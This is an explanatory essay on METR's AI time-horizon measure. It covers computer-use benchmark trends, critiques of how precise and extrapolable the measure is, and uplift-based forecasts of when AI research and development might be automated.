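These scores allow a rough check of the 2025 trend. If the horizon for computer use in March 2025 was two minutes, a fiftieth of 100 minutes, doubling every four months would bring it to 27 minutes in June 2026 and 76 minutes in December. Kwa's shortcut, applied as if every OSWorld 2.0 task had the median length, gives about 20 minutes for Opus 4.8 and 74 minutes for Opus 5. This agreement is closer than such a rough method can be expected to produce. A second leaderboard entry for Opus 5 at the same effort setting has a score of 31.4%, which would mean a horizon of only 39 minutes. Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Steel.dev, which tracks such results, notes that this run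 used modified tasks and grading.

With either score for Opus 5, the computer-use horizon has doubled about every four to five months since March 2025, matching the pace METR estimated. It is now 39 to 74 minutes, about where the software horizon was between o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025, so the two-year lag has hardly changed. The software horizon is now about a work week. If that is 40 hours, it is still 30 to 60 times as long as the computer-use horizon.

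XLANG Lab wrote that software trends "transfer only partially" to computer use. Of the tasks that people could finish in under 30 minutes, 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. For example, a person can quickly close a pop-up that moves around the screen, but an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be.

However, the share of tasks that were hard for agents still rose with length, to 57% for tasks taking people between 30 minutes and two hours and 76% for longer ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and no model completed more than 10% of those between 137 and 163 minutes. If the shorter tasks typically take half an hour, this decline implies a slope of at least 0.4. That is gentler than on METR's suite but above the minimum of 0.25, so a time horizon for this work is imprecise but meaningful.

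The new results also bear on why computer use was so far behind. When OSWorld's creators examined 550 failures on the original benchmark, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, as the reader of Kwa's quick take had suspected. Models have since become much better at clicking accurately. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding the right place on a screen, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab found that agents mostly failed instead by forgetting instructions, missing messages that arrived partway through, guessing when they should have asked the user, and not checking their work. Kwa's guess about acting coherently fits these long tasks better than the two-minute tasks that prompted it.

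### Work outside the benchmarks

The nine benchmarks cover only a small part of paid work. METR noted that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. A commenter on the quick take had similarly complained that white-collar work other than software was missing. METR expected time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

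The choice of benchmarks probably makes AI look better than it is. Researchers prefer tasks that are cheap to run and score, which are also the easiest to improve on with RL. They may also build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would bias the growth rates upwards. METR did not know whether real work was harder for AI by a constant factor or whether AI was also improving on it more slowly. Kwa had guessed that improvement was slower on realistic tasks. Slower improvement would delay a forecast date much more than a constant factor would.

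By late 2026, Snorkel AI had listed benchmarks for several of the missing kinds of office work. The best agents passed 46% of its legal tasks and 30.5% of its insurance underwriting tasks, but only 15.8% of the tasks in MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets. These scores show that ability is uneven, but comparing them with METR's trend would require measuring how long the tasks take people.

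METR thought the hardest skills might matter most for forecasting. A job that needs ten skills still needs a person if AI has only nine of them, so the date of full automation may depend on the last skill AI acquires. METR therefore wanted more data on domains where AI has short time horizons, but in 2025 it had little beyond its data on computer use.

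## How far can the trend be trusted to date transformative AI?

Transformative AI usually means AI that can automate most research or most economic work, though forecasters' definitions vary. METR's paper estimated a date for a narrower milestone, a one-month horizon on software tasks, but many readers used its chart as a guide to transformative AI. Kwa thought the evidence did not support their conclusions. Around New Year 2026, he posted a list of the measure's limitations to LessWrong, headed "Reasons time horizon is overrated and misinterpreted". METR published an edited version, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, on 22 January 2026. Most of the limitations matter little for the long-run slope but a great deal when using it to predict a date.

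### One model's figure

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval comes from resampling the tasks at random and refitting the curve. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom. That is 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of progress at four months per doubling.

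Earlier intervals were about a factor of two in each direction and widened as models began to saturate the suite. Comparisons between models are a little more precise because models' results are correlated. Even so, Kwa thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, blamed a shortage of tasks. The best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and only 14 of the suite's tasks were that long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks between one and two hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes, because it failed every task between two and four hours and this pulled the fitted curve down. There were about six of those, mostly cybersecurity contests. Since METR had published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on a few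 subjects. It might even do so by accident, because AI companies already train for cybersecurity and machine learning.

shash42 also suspected that the method produced the exponential trend almost automatically, since a model's overall accuracy and a fixed slope were enough to reproduce it. A commenter noted that Opus 4.5 scored 75% on the suite, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, although Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon and three times o3's. A METR employee replied that many other curves give the same exponential. In this account, the trend appears because the task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate. Another reader estimated the horizons without assuming any particular curve and got wider intervals but a similar trend.

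These replies address the choice of curve but not which subjects the tasks cover. Kwa agreed that the number and distribution of tasks belonged near the top of his list. He argued that the paper's important results were the slope and the extrapolated date, which are determined by six years of models. Because the trend line starts with GPT-2's time horizon of two seconds, it does not depend much on 14 tasks.

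### The slope

Kwa argues that the slope is reliable because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR had overestimated every length by the same factor, all the points would shift equally and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time only slightly. If METR's figures were right for the shortest tasks but increasingly too high for longer ones, reaching twice the true length for the longest, the true range would be 12.3 doublings, and a measured doubling time of 7 months should be about 7.6.

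Two re-analyses from late 2026 support Kwa. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would move models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian had found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. On tasks they had left out of the fit, their revised curve predicted success better than METR's, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. It also moved some of those horizons outside METR's 95% intervals.

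But they did not challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, a simple rescaling matched METR's points almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on these tasks well, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

An error only in the long tasks is more troublesome. Tom Cunningham, Kwa's colleague at METR, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. On the original suite, the horizon tripled in the seven months between o3 and Opus 4.5. If METR had overestimated the length of tasks near Opus 4.5's horizon by 50% relative to those near o3's, the horizon really only doubled in those seven months, and there was no acceleration. Explaining away the growth up to November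 2026 in the same way would take a fourfold error, which is much less plausible.

Analysis choices can have a similar effect. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) reported that modelling assumptions matter more as the task suite saturates. The regularization mistake it had just corrected affected the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. Errors of this kind distort the most recent part of the trend, which is the part that forecasts based on the recent pace depend on.

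Similar growth on other benchmarks is only partly reassuring. In a comment at Transformer, an AI publication, Nathan Witkin argued that the benchmarks in Kwa's comparison share METR's sources of error, and that the leading AI companies train their models hard to do well on all of these benchmarks.

### What a long horizon would mean

Even if an AI's 50% horizon were perfectly measured at 40 hours, people might still be unable to hand over some shorter tasks. Kwa noted that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are costly or hard to detect. With a slope of 0.6, the 98% horizon is 6.5 doublings below the 50% horizon, so this AI's 98% horizon would be only 27 minutes.

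That figure is doubtful because METR's curve has only two parameters and cannot fit a model's results on the easiest and hardest tasks separately. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can get a flatter curve and a shorter 80% horizon. In the LessWrong version of his list, Kwa called the 80% horizons "kind of fake". Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

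Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that AI takes over. An AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to resolve.

Horizons of months are even harder to interpret, because every task in METR-HRS is self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve other people. Kwa asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could do a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project alone. There is no right answer, because the suite has no tasks that involve an exchange with a person.

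The tasks in the original paper are less messy than real work such as research. On the paper's "messiness" scale of 0 to 16, the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Nguyen and Fithian added that difficulty need not keep rising with task length as it does in the present suite. If three-month tasks were barely harder than week-long ones, a small improvement would raise a model's time horizon from a week to three months.

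### Growth that speeds up

An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is coming, the doubling time must eventually get shorter. Kwa considered this a good argument for superexponential growth at some point, but there is little data on how superexponential it would be.

If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months. When r is below 1, infinitely many doublings take only d/(1 − r) months. The table shows the number of months to reach each horizon, starting from o3's 1.5 hours in April 2025 with a first doubling of four months.

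| Each later doubling | 40 hours | 167 hours | 2,000 hours | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes equally long | 19 | 27 | 42 | Never |
| Takes 5% less time | 17 | 24 | 33 | 80 |
| Takes 10% less time | 16 | 20 | 27 | 40 |

The horizons in the three rows reach 40 hours within about three months of one another. That is less than one doubling time, and a single model's horizon estimate can easily be off by that much. Yet the horizon becomes infinite in August 2028 in the last row, in December 2031 in the middle row and never in the first. Jonas Moss showed the same problem with METR's own data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitting four growth models that matched the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future.

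This uncertainty also affects forecasts built on the trend. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), successor to the forecasting models behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimates when AI will fully automate coding, a milestone called Automated Coder. Its central forecast was three to five years later than that of the earlier models. Kwa pointed out that changing one parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each successive doubling gets, can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

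A member of the AI Futures team agreed with the list and replied that the range was, if anything, too narrow. In the model, doublings can also get longer, which can push the date back indefinitely. With this person's own settings, purely exponential growth led to an Automated Coder in 2035. They put little weight on that date because it also depends on the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, which is disputed too.

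Comparing AI with people's actual success rates makes the growth look faster. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defined the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers, who also succeed less often on longer tasks. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, and the post estimated that models would reach human level at all task lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027.

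The measure is very unstable, however, because when the human and AI curves are almost parallel, a tiny change in either moves their crossing point a long way. By one reader's calculation, Claude already had a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The post's author accepted that METR needed better human data, but said that a stronger human baseline moved the estimated date only from early to late 2026. Kwa had noted that METR's testers often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty, so their success rate is a poor measure of what skilled people can do.

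### After the one-month coder

Steve Newman, a programmer who writes about AI, argued in spring 2025 that the paper left a long gap between its target and artificial general intelligence. Using Kwa's fast rate of 3.5 months per doubling, he calculated that the time horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to a month in about 24 months, by April 2027. An AI with that horizon would still fail half of its month-long tasks, and those tasks would be tidy, self-contained programming projects. If it took only two more years to reach an AI that could do nearly everything people do, the date would be 2029. If realistic tasks followed the seven-month trend instead, the date would be another two years later.

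Newman also estimated part of the gap. Requiring 80% reliability shortens the horizon about fivefold, and comparing AI with workers who know the project shortens it about another tenfold. Overcoming the combined factor of 50 would take about 40 months if the horizon doubles every seven months.

One commenter objected that the tenfold penalty came from short tasks, and argued that a newcomer to a one-month project might need two months, or six in a difficult field, but not ten months. Newman agreed that the penalty should shrink. The commenter also thought that AI completing month-long software projects would be strong evidence that general AI was only a few years away, which is compatible with Newman's date of 2029.

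The first part of Newman's calculation has held up. With the horizon at about a work week in November 2026, a one-month horizon is two doublings away. It would arrive in summer 2027 at four months per doubling, and in early 2028 even if growth immediately slowed to the old pace. Kwa's list still gave 2030 as the extrapolated date, which now looks about two years too late. Newman's "few years" after that point were a guess, and a longer trend line can't be used to check it. That period would be shorter if AI sped up AI research.

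### Measuring the speed-up directly

Kwa came to prefer forecasts based on uplift, the factor by which AI increases researchers' output. On 10 February 2026 he published a forecasting model that makes no use of time horizons, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. Its core is an equation for how fast software efficiency S improves:

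dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how much harder further improvements become. People work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so automation multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − f). Kwa put f between a quarter and a half in January 2026, which gives a multiplier of 1.33 to 2. As S and C grow, f rises along an S-shaped curve, and the added labour makes S grow faster.

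In the median simulation, AI automates more than 99% of AI research and development in 2032. Most simulations have research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, which Kwa called "clearly transformative AI". He chose cautious assumptions for the simulations, including no superexponential growth in capability and no full automation. He thought any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

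The model also has an uncertain parameter, which sets how readily better AI turns into more automation. Across Kwa's range for it, going from 50% to 99% automation requires the product of C and S to grow between 1,000-fold and 240-million-fold. At the growth he assumed for January 2026, about 13-fold a year, that would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. This range is narrower than 2028 to 2050, but the inputs were educated guesses and the exercise took him about 15 hours. He could not test the model on the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that, without better data, uplift would give much tighter intervals than time horizons.

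Asking people how much AI helps them is one source of such data, though a poor one. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and by a factor of 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they remembered an earlier METR experiment in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

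In July, Kwa (2026) tried to infer uplift from output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, a standard economic model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa settled on about 2.5 to account for AI helping less with important code, but noted that others at METR disagreed. AI may also write longer code for the same job, and his rough estimate of that effect would lower the uplift to about 2.

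Research also needs computing power, so AI speeds up progress less than it speeds up researchers. Kwa used a formula from Greenblatt to convert an uplift of 2.8 into research progress 1.77 times as fast. He guessed that AI might double the overall pace within about a year.

Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of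 a doubling, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. This is very close to Kwa's 1.77, but both estimates are too rough for the match to mean much.

The finding has serious limits. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, the weakness Kwa had identified in time horizons. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

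Cotra, who had no part in METR's assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. How strongly it compounds is the same kind of unknown as the parameter that moves the AI Futures date by 22 years, and an interval of 1.3 to 3 does little to narrow the possibilities.
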